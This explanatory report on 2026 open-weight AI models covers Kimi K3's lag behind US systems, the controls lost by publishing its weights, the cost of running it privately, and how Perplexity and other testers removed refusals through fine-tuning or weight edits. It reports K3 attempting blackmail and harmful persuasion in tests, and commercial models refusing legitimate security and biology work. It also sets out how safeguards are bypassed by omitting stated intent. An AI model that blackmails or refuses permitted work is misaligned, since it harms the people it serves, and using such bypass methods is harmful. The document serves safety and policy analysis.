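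China's commerce ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that independent researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence.

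Several analysts accept that distillation happened but doubt that it explains K3's success. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and had met some of Moonshot's researchers in China, thought distillation contributed little at most. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, wrote that it could not explain away K3's performance. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the company. Mowshowitz considers distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story" but far from all of it.

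The dispute over distillation doesn't change the lag, which compares what models can do regardless of how they learned it. Distillation matters more for forecasts. If Chinese companies depend heavily on the outputs of American models, they will find it harder to overtake American companies, and better protection of those outputs could slow them down.

### How many months

In May, ten weeks before K3, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* treated K3 as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. But Axios cited K3's performance on general benchmarks, whereas Amodei's estimate was about hacking.

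Estimates made after the launch range from weeks to eight months. They differ mainly in what they measure.

| Author | Date (2026) | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May | 6–12 months | Most dangerous hacking abilities, before K3 |
| Fedasiuk | After K3's launch | Weeks | Frontier AI in general |
| scaling01 | July | 1.2–1.6 months | Artificial Analysis index |
| Lambert | July | 3–5 months | Launch results and public rankings |
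| scaling01 | July | 4.4–5.3 months | Preliminary score on Epoch AI's index |
| Mowshowitz | July | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Benchmarks, private tests and users' reports |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher | July | About 8 months | Estimated quality of pre-training |

scaling01's two figures come from the same method applied to different indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days before it. Agentic work and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and those are K3's strengths. Epoch AI's index takes into account how hard each benchmark is, much as CAISI's method does. There K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, both several months older. scaling01 calculated that score from the early results available, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, so it is not an official Epoch AI figure. Fitted trend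 lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert K3's hacking results into a lag in months, but earlier tests allow a rough estimate. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Opus 4.6 was about five months older than K3, so K3 probably trailed by no more than five months on similar tests. On the range, GLM-5.2 had matched only Opus 4.5, so K3's lag there could be as long as nearly eight months. Mowshowitz judged K3 clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced just over three months before K3, and this suggests a lag of at least three months. K3's lag at hacking was therefore probably between three and eight months, and Amodei's estimate overlaps with the upper part of that.

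scaling01 also projected when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's general ability and arrived at March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. At hacking, at least one Chinese company seems to have needed much less time. The House committees report that in September an American AI developer found the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai's former name) comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits by itself. This was presumably GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had held back for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

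The committees concluded that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in critical areas such as hacking. Their example comes from an unnamed competitor of Zhipu and concerns one skill. It implies a lag of four to five months, measured between the two models' announcements. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 came from different hacking tests.

K3 trails American systems by weeks on popular benchmarks of programming and office work, but the evidence best fits a lag of four to six months in general ability. The lag at hacking is less certain and depends on the task, though results for both K3 and GLM-5.3 are consistent with about four to seven months.

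## What Moonshot gave up when it published Kimi K3's weights

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions on 20 July 2026, four days after launching Kimi K3, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It published the model's weights a week later. Willison noted that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

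For eleven days, Moonshot alone decided who could use K3 and on what terms. It still decides this for its own service, but whoever runs any other copy decides for that copy.

### Moonshot's controls before and after release

Filtering is the control whose loss is easiest to measure. In August, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service, where a filter screens requests, with the published weights running without such a filter on the servers of Together, an American cloud company.

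| K3's behaviour in the test | Moonshot's service | Weights on Together's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless questions | 70% | 4% |
| Refused harmful questions | 98% | 86.5% |
| Tried to persuade someone of something plainly harmful | 0% | 58% |
| Resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |

Moonshot's filter seems to have stopped most of the harmful requests that K3 would have answered, but it also blocked most of the harmless ones. It was especially strict about biology. When Agarwal asked 1,273 multiple-choice questions that roughly measure knowledge useful for biological weapons, Moonshot's service returned blank answers to 93.1% of them. Without the filter, K3 got 88.9% right. Publishing the weights therefore made K3 more useful to ordinary users and gave everyone access to knowledge that Moonshot had been withholding.

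Agarwal ran the audit alone, and the two set-ups differed in more than the filter. K3 reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on Together's, although Moonshot describes reasoning as always on in its model card. This difference could explain much of the gap in persuasion and blackmail, but not the blank answers, which Agarwal attributes to the filter.

Moonshot can also look for suspicious patterns in the requests that reach its own servers, such as a customer splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces, but it receives none of the requests sent to other copies. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that users of open-weight models may not know whether the models "phone home" with their data. The weights cannot send data by themselves, though the software used to run them could. An operator who wants to hide can inspect that software, replace it or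 disconnect the machine from the internet.

Government testers benefit from the same privacy. CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers without depending on Z.ai for access. Before K3's weights were released, its hosting arrangements limited what testers could do.

Banning a user works only where the user needs an account. During the audit, OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for "prohibitive biological use" about two days after he began sending biology questions to one of its models for comparison. He was also using another OpenAI model to grade answers. OpenAI's system caught a researcher instead of an attacker, but it did cut him off. Moonshot can also close accounts, but someone it bans from K3 can open an account with another host or download the weights.

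Publishing the weights also made flaws harder to correct, because operators who like a flaw in K3 can keep using the old file. Providers of closed models can block a jailbreak for all users at once, though their models are not secure by default. Far.ai, a research nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

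Moonshot limited access to K3 in July by pausing subscriptions for commercial reasons. It could have shut the model down completely that week if testers had found something alarming. It lost that option when it published the weights. UK AISI lists this loss of control among the benefits of open-weight models, because users get a dependable base that the provider cannot change or discontinue. A company that builds a product on K3 does not have to worry that Moonshot will retire the model or make its filter stricter.

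Moonshot had business reasons to accept the loss. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that American export controls had left Chinese developers short of computing power. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve K3 on chips that Moonshot does not have, so the model spreads much further than Moonshot's servers would allow. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its own service.

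### The licence and the outside hosts

K3's licence applies to every copy and is stricter with businesses than K2's. The K2 licence only required very large products to display the model's name. K3's licence keeps that rule for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It also requires any company that sells access to the model, and that together with its affiliates takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use.

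Moonshot could use these agreements to make large hosts filter requests or report abuse, but the published licence mentions neither. Its only rule on conduct is to obey the law. A private operator needs no agreement with Moonshot, because the exemption for internal use covers any use that gives third parties no access to the software, its outputs or its capabilities. Using K3 to commit a crime breaches the licence, but a claim for breach of contract is unlikely to deter someone willing to risk prison.

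Outside hosts have more practical power because they can filter their customers' requests, and they don't have to write the filter themselves. The French company Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. But hosts compete for customers, and Willison found that most providers charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host that blocked as many harmless questions as Moonshot's filter did would give customers a good reason to switch to another host with the same model at the same price.

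Hosts are also businesses with names and bank accounts, so a court or regulator can find them. Someone planning a serious crime therefore has reason to run a private copy instead. The only technical obstacle left on a private copy is K3's refusal training, which UK AISI describes as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Testers removed the refusal training from an earlier Kimi model for less than $500.

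### What it takes to run K3 in private

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do its calculations. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at about four bits (half a byte) each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual file is somewhat larger because the storage format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights and some parts of the model use more than four bits per weight. Hyperstack, which rents out accelerators, measured the file at 1,560.94 gigabytes.

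NVIDIA's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eleven hold 1,551 gigabytes, about ten too few for K3's weights, so the minimum is twelve. That leaves 131 gigabytes for the text the model is working on and everything else it needs while running. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, because it consists largely of 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them each time. This greatly reduces the calculation required but not the memory, since the next token may require different experts.

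Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so real installations are larger than the minimum. The table shows how K3's file fits on some common set-ups.

| Accelerators | Total memory | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 NVIDIA B200 | 1,536 GB | About 25 GB too small |
| 12 NVIDIA H200 | 1,692 GB | 131 GB to spare |
| 16 NVIDIA H200 | 2,256 GB | About 695 GB to spare |
| 8 NVIDIA B300 | 2,304 GB | About 743 GB to spare |
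| 32 NVIDIA H100 | 2,560 GB | About 1,000 GB to spare |

The figures for the B200 and B300 come from Spheron, another cloud company. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of a widely used program for running models, describes a single server with eight B300s as the simplest option. Even there, it says, the model barely fits, because long documents and simultaneous users quickly take up the spare memory. For H200s, the guide recommends two servers, or 16 accelerators. NVIDIA's instructions for K3 use 32.

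Few people would buy such equipment to try out a model, but they can rent it. Hyperstack's guide to K3 uses 32 H100s, which are older and smaller accelerators, at $2 an hour each, or $64 an hour in total. At that rate, six hours cost $384, a day $1,536 and a 30-day month about $46,000. These are only rough estimates, because prices vary by company and type of accelerator.

Running K3 privately is expensive for someone who runs one task at a time. In vLLM's tests on newer accelerators, K3 produced 118 tokens a second for a single user without special speed-ups, or about 425,000 an hour. A host charging $15 per million tokens would bill about $6.40 for that output, plus a charge for input. A private operator would pay about ten times as much to rent Hyperstack's machines, assuming they ran as fast as the ones vLLM tested. The difference shrinks when many tasks share the same machines, as they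 would in a company or a large criminal operation.

At these prices, universities, medium-sized companies and criminal groups that have already made money from ransomware can afford to run K3 in private for long periods. An individual could pay for a few evenings. Rented machines are less private than owned ones because the cloud company knows who is paying, and it can also end the contract. But the cloud company doesn't need to read the requests, since it is renting out computing power, whereas a company that hosts the model receives every request.

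Compression lowers the cost, but Moonshot has already done the easiest part by training K3 to work with four-bit weights from the start of the later training stage. Cutting them to two bits would shrink the file to roughly 0.7 or 0.8 terabytes, but would probably reduce the model's quality noticeably. An operator who accepts slow answers can also keep most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than an accelerator's.

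Choosing a smaller model saves more. Kimi K2.6, with a trillion weights, runs on a single server of eight H200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. At four bits each, the 285 billion weights of DeepSeek's V4 Flash would take up about 143 gigabytes and barely fit on two H100s. Both models are weaker than K3, so an operator has to weigh the lower cost against what the task requires.

Retraining K3 to remove its refusals would take more memory than running it, but only one person has to do it. The licence allows people to share altered versions, and someone who downloads one needs only the hardware to run it.

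### How much the models refuse before anyone alters them

An operator gains little by removing a model's refusals if they are already weak. K3's refusals seem to depend heavily on how a request is worded. On Together's servers it refused 86.5% of plainly harmful questions, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Testers have studied this in more detail in GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before K3.

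SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. The model refused none of them, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

CAISI's results are more mixed. It wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, the benchmark on flaws in Chrome. These tasks require a working exploit but state no malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task allowed up to 300 messages. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often and in more detail than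 the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

These results are compatible with SaferAI's if SaferAI's tasks, like those from ExploitBench, did not state a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2's training seems to make it refuse based more on stated intent than on the work itself. An attacker can get around that by leaving out the reason for the request, without a jailbreak or any change to the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro's few refusals on hacking tasks were similarly easy to get past.

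CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. This protection is more likely than refusals to remain in private copies, because it serves the operator's interests. Refusals protect other people from the operator, so an operator with bad intentions has a reason to remove them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training intact in all its tests and describes the results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.

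The comparison with Claude also needs care, because CAISI's safeguard tests ran the American models with their providers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with none, as on a private server. This fairly compares what users get, but it does not show how much the American models would refuse by themselves. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of hacking tasks on seven closed and three open-weight models, separated the models' own refusals from those caused by providers' safeguards. Providers' filters, or automatic switches to another model, accounted for 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals (99.5%).

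Closed models might therefore look much more like GLM-5.2 if their developers published the weights. The figure doesn't prove this, because a filter can block a request that the model itself would have refused. But it suggests that much of the difference in SaferAI's test came from Anthropic's servers and not from Claude's weights.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, but this seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their results fit the pattern CAISI found in GLM-5.2.

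### When refusals get in the way of defenders

Security staff do much of the same work as attackers. They look for flaws, write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and study malicious code. A model that refuses all of this gives attackers less help, but it is also much less useful to security staff.

Hugging Face ran into this problem when commercial models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. Its security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands and stolen credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials did not leave Hugging Face's systems.

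Other tests suggest this case was not unusual. In *CyberDualEval*, five of the seven closed models completed none of the tasks the study classed as risky, while the open-weight models completed about 60% of them. But the same five also refused every request to demonstrate a flaw, so they could not complete 157 of the 587 tasks the study classed as safe. The open-weight models also scored highest on the safe tasks, between 61.9% and 68.2%.

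Safeguards also block legitimate work outside security. On Moonshot's in-house programming benchmark, which includes some security tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused 14 of the 80 tasks or passed them to a weaker model. In biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on legitimate research tasks that could conceivably help someone do harm. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks, so some developers block far less legitimate work than others.

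Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that AI systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, so attackers would benefit from a new model sooner. The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue, because few potential victims have a security team that can run a large model on its own machines at short notice. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advised defenders to have a private model ready before an attack.

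A provider can also try to identify the defenders in advance. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Axios reported that Z.ai set up a similar scheme for GLM-5.3, giving chosen security partners access in controlled environments. Such schemes avoid some of the problems with filters, because the provider judges the user as well as the request. But they can give defenders a head start only while the provider keeps the weights to itself, so Moonshot had that option with K3 for eleven days.

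## How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to drop its political refusals

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published the weights of R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek R1 named for the year of American independence. R1 had refused many questions about Chinese politics or answered them with official slogans, and Perplexity wanted a version that answered them factually. R1 1776 is a convenient example of what fine-tuning changes in a model and what it leaves unchanged, because the retraining was lawful and outsiders have tested the result.

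### Censorship in the weights

China requires AI developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values", as the newsletter article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains. DeepSeek enforces this partly through filters on its service and partly through training, so the downloaded model still has some of the censorship. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but other companies' models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China 97.3% of the time and declined the other 2.7%. In a separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics.

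CAISI measures political censorship by asking a model politically sensitive questions and calculating the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with. In CAISI's December 2025 evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was close to that of R1-0528, a later version of R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Three months earlier, with a smaller set of questions, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models in that evaluation.

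A simpler way to measure censorship is to count refusals. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 study in which Chinese models refused 30–60% of 145 political questions and Western models refused 0–3%. But a model can stop refusing and still be censored. Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that a Qwen model Alibaba released in April 2025 refused a quarter of the political questions asked in Chinese. Two Qwen models from February 2026 refused none, but their answers got the worst possible score for slant. Frank used only 16 questions per model and a single AI judge, so the exact figures mean little, but a test that counted only refusals would have rated the newer models as uncensored.

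### What Perplexity did

Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission to retrain R1. DeepSeek had restricted the redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, but it released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, as Stanford HAI noted. Perplexity released R1 1776 under the same licence.

Perplexity's experts first identified about 300 topics that China censors. The company used a classifier, a program that sorts text, to find 40,000 user prompts on those topics in several languages, and discarded any that contained personal information. It paired each prompt with a factual answer, including reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. Finding good answers was one of the hardest parts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, and Perplexity did not disclose where they came from.

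To test the result, Perplexity put about 1,000 other prompts to several models and had people and AI judges rate how evasive or censored the answers were. R1 censored about 85% of them and R1 1776 censored none. DeepSeek's V3 censored about 73%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5% and OpenAI's GPT-4o none. These rates depend heavily on which questions are asked and how the answers are judged. Naseh and colleagues, for example, found that V3 censored only 13.4% of the questions that R1 had censored.

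Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the new model's reasoning as "on par" with R1's. On three of four public benchmarks, the two models differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On the fourth, AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, they scored 79.8% and 80.96%. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the difference is about a third of a problem.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

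At each point in a training answer, the model gives the correct next token some probability p. Fine-tuning changes every weight slightly in the direction that raises p:

new weight = old weight + η × (∂ ln p / ∂ weight)

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the logarithm of p changes as that weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If raising the weight would lower p, the expression is negative, so the weight goes down.

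The model calculates p by giving every possible token a score and converting the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The upward push on the wanted token's score is 1 − p, so it is strongest when p is lowest. Suppose R1 gives the first token of a factual answer about Tiananmen Square a 2% probability and the first token of its stock reply 95%. The push on the factual token is 0.98. Once repeated training has raised that token's probability to 97%, the push falls to 0.03, and the first token of the stock reply has a probability of at most 3%.

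Training has to change R1 much less for most of the answer, because once R1 has begun a factual account of the protests, it can already predict many of the tokens that follow. Perplexity also wrote its answers in R1's own style of reasoning, which probably kept the changes small and helps explain why the benchmark scores hardly moved.

A model uses the same weights to answer every question, so training it on some questions can change its answers to others. Naseh and colleagues showed this by adding censorship to a small Qwen model. They mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other political topics, while its scores in mathematics and science stayed about the same.

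R1 has 671 billion weights, and changing all of them takes more computing power than most university researchers have. A low-rank update is a cheaper method. A model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. Take a matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns. A low-rank update leaves it unchanged during training and trains two thin matrices instead, one measuring 8,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,000. Multiplying them together produces a table of the original size, which the operator adds to the original matrix. The number of weights to train is:

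- full matrix: 8,000 × 8,000 = 64,000,000
- two thin matrices: (8,000 × 16) + (16 × 8,000) = 256,000

The low-rank update therefore trains only 0.4% as many numbers. Common training methods also keep about three extra numbers in memory for each weight they change, so the update reduces these extra numbers from 192 million to 768,000. The update is less flexible, however, because it can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. That is often enough to teach a model a new habit, such as answering instead of deflecting, but it is less suited to teaching a large body of new facts. The original weights must still fit in memory because the model needs them to make predictions, so retraining a model the size of R1 this way is cheaper but still requires powerful servers.

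### What outside tests found

Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their English questions to R1 1776, and it censored none of them. But when a developer who posts as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. The retraining may have carried over poorly from one language to another, even though Perplexity's examples were multilingual.

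Compression can also bring censorship back. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The full-precision copy refused none of the political topics they tried, but a copy that stored each weight in eight bits instead of 16 refused ten groups of those topics, including Taiwan and human rights. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running a compressed version, while its developers had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. xlr8harder's test came before then, so compression could also explain the refusals in that test if the requests went through Perplexity's service.

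Rounding is a likely cause. Suppose the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.01 and fine-tuning has moved a weight from 0.300 to 0.304. Compression rounds it back to 0.30, which erases the change. If this happens to enough weights, the old behaviour returns. Private operators often compress models to save memory, so they cannot assume that a retrained model will behave the same way after compression.

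R1 1776's answers may also be less accurate than those the original R1 can give. Naseh and colleagues found a prompting method that got the original R1 to answer 97.86% of their questions in full, without changing its weights. On a sample of 600 questions, they had two OpenAI models judge whether those answers or R1 1776's were more accurate. One chose the original R1's answer in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58.2%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judges compared answers but did not count errors, so the size of the problem is unclear. Still, a loss of accuracy on Chinese politics could easily have gone undetected in Perplexity's benchmarks, which covered mathematics and general knowledge.

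### Why the knowledge was still there

People often describe refusals as a thin layer over a model's abilities. Models learn to refuse late in training, from far less data than the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. Undoing the refusals also takes little data. Even at 1,000 tokens each, Perplexity's 40,000 examples would total only 40 million tokens.

Refusal is also a general behavior, so training a model on examples from some topics affects its answers on others. Facts do not generalize this way, since learning the date of one protest does not teach a model the date of another. Filtering facts out of the training data is therefore harder to undo than refusal training.

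Several experiments suggest that censored models keep the facts they withhold. R1 readily summarised and translated articles on subjects it would not discuss when asked directly. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues asked a small Qwen model 90 questions on censored topics, ten times each, and checked its answers against more than 1,500 facts (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). The model revealed 26% of the facts at first, and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. The examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Some false answers remained whichever method the researchers used.

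In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) objects to the idea that refusals are a thin layer an operator can simply peel off. Refusals share weights with the model's knowledge, so removing them can do damage elsewhere in the model. Lin uses R1 as an example and calls its censorship "a substantial but partly editable component" of what it learned. Refusals can fairly be called thin in the sense that they take little training, but they are not stored in a separate layer.

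Frank found a clear case of such damage when he suppressed the internal signal that marks a question as politically sensitive in Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model. The model stopped refusing but confused events, and some answers described Pearl Harbor when the question was about Tiananmen Square. Three other small models did not confuse events, but they had censored little to begin with, and their accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32.

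Some political slant may come from pre-training, and removing refusals would not remove it. A study in *Nature*, reported by Fortune (2026), found evidence that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence what models say about China. This affects American models too. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

### Whether safety refusals are as easy to remove

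R1 1776 suggests that fine-tuning could remove safety refusals as well as political ones. That inference holds only if developers train both kinds in similar ways and to similar depths.

Frank's experiments suggest that models recognise politically sensitive requests and dangerous ones separately. While a model processes text, its internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. Frank found the direction in which the average state for politically sensitive questions differed from the average for similar harmless ones, then did the same for dangerous requests. The cosine between the two directions would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated. In four of five small models, it stayed close to 0. In GLM-4, an older model from Z.ai, it reached 0.93 with one set of political questions but only 0.16 with a broader set.

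With the political signal suppressed, Qwen3-8B refused or evaded about 1% of political questions, compared with 58% when the safety signal was suppressed instead. An operator could therefore remove political refusals and leave safety refusals largely in place, or the reverse. But the separate signals don't show that one kind of refusal is harder to remove by retraining than the other, and Frank did not measure how much retraining it would take to remove each.

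Rager and colleagues found that the compressed R1 1776 refused most requests involving fraud, weapons and other illegal or dangerous activities. But compression had restored the political refusals and could have restored these too, so the result doesn't show that safety refusals survived the retraining.

R1's political refusals may have been firmer than its safety refusals. It censored every question on about two-thirds of the sensitive topics that Naseh and colleagues tested, whereas in DeepSeek's own safety test it gave unsafe answers about a quarter of the time without its filter. Perplexity still removed most of the political censorship, at least in English. That gives little reason to expect R1's safety refusals to be harder to remove, although how often a model refuses is a poor predictor of how well its refusals survive retraining. Direct tests, such as one in which researchers fine-tuned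 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to comply with harmful requests, are better evidence.

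## How testers removed Kimi K2.5's safety refusals for under $500

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without publishing a safety evaluation, so outside researchers did their own and published it in April as *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. They tested the released model and also fine-tuned a copy to stop it refusing. The fine-tuning cost less than $500 in computing and took about ten hours of work. It cut refusals on a benchmark of harmful requests from 100% to 5%.

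### K2.5 as Moonshot released it

The researchers compared K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out in November and December 2025. K2.5 was about as capable as the two American models on subjects that matter for both research and weapons, but it refused far fewer requests connected with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It was competent at hacking but did not seem to match frontier models at finding and exploiting flaws by itself.

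The model refused everything on the harm benchmark, but its refusals here were weak. The likely reason is that such benchmarks consist mostly of requests with an obviously bad purpose, whereas many questions about dangerous germs or chemicals could come from a student or a laboratory. GLM-5.2 showed a similar split in CAISI's hacking tests.

### What the fine-tuning changed

In principle, the testers used the same method Perplexity had used to retrain R1, but they wanted the model to comply with harmful requests. The altered K2.5 answered 19 out of 20 requests that the original had refused, and it kept most of its other abilities.

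A person who first had to learn how to retrain a model with a trillion weights would need more than ten hours, but the learning may not take very long. In *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, someone who had focused on AI safety for little more than a month describes getting K2.5 to answer harmful questions "in extreme detail". That person may already have been a good programmer, so this does not mean that anyone could do it.

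The drop from 100% to 5% on the refusal benchmark shows only that K2.5 became more willing to answer harmful requests. A detailed, confident answer can still be wrong. Testers can check malicious code by running it on an isolated machine, but checking instructions for a weapon would take specialists and perhaps a laboratory. Anyone following those instructions would also need materials and practical skill. The test therefore shows that K2.5's refusals are easy to remove, but not that an amateur could build a working weapon with the altered model's help.

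Other models have lost their refusals as thoroughly as K2.5. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of how terrorists might misuse AI, found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open-weight models that had been modified to remove their refusals.

### The cost compared with other models

Researchers have been removing refusals cheaply since at least 2023. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes how they did this by fine-tuning a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Llama 2 70B had been the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta had put a lot of work into its safety training. The researchers spent less than $200 to rent a single accelerator and produce the training examples.

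Lermen and colleagues then asked the original and the altered model 783 harmful questions in seven categories. The original refused 744 of them and the altered model refused five. Software counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which can miss a refusal in unusual words, so a person also read all of the altered model's answers. They also added 103 questions about copyright, which their training examples did not cover. Including these, the altered model refused 1.9% of the questions, which implies about 12 refusals on copyright, so most of the effect carried over to that subject.

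By the following year, the same job cost far less. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals of Meta's Llama 3 on a single accelerator, in five minutes for the 8-billion-weight version and 45 minutes for the 70-billion-weight version.

The most expensive example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that testers in Anthropic's study of the model used about 2,200 accelerator-hours, which cost roughly $4,400, and changed the weights directly instead of fine-tuning on examples. Refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about 600 hours.

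| Model | Year of test | Computing cost | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion weights | 2023 | Under $200 | 95% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 2024 | Under $0.50 | – | – |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 2024 | Under $2.50 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion weights | 2026 | Under $500 | 100% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3, Anthropic's test | 2026 | About $4,400 | Over 90% | 2–12% |
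| GLM-5.3, experienced team (estimate) | 2026 | About $1,200 | – | – |

The refusal rates come from different sets of questions, so they do not show which model's refusals were removed most completely. The Llama 2 cost also includes producing training examples.

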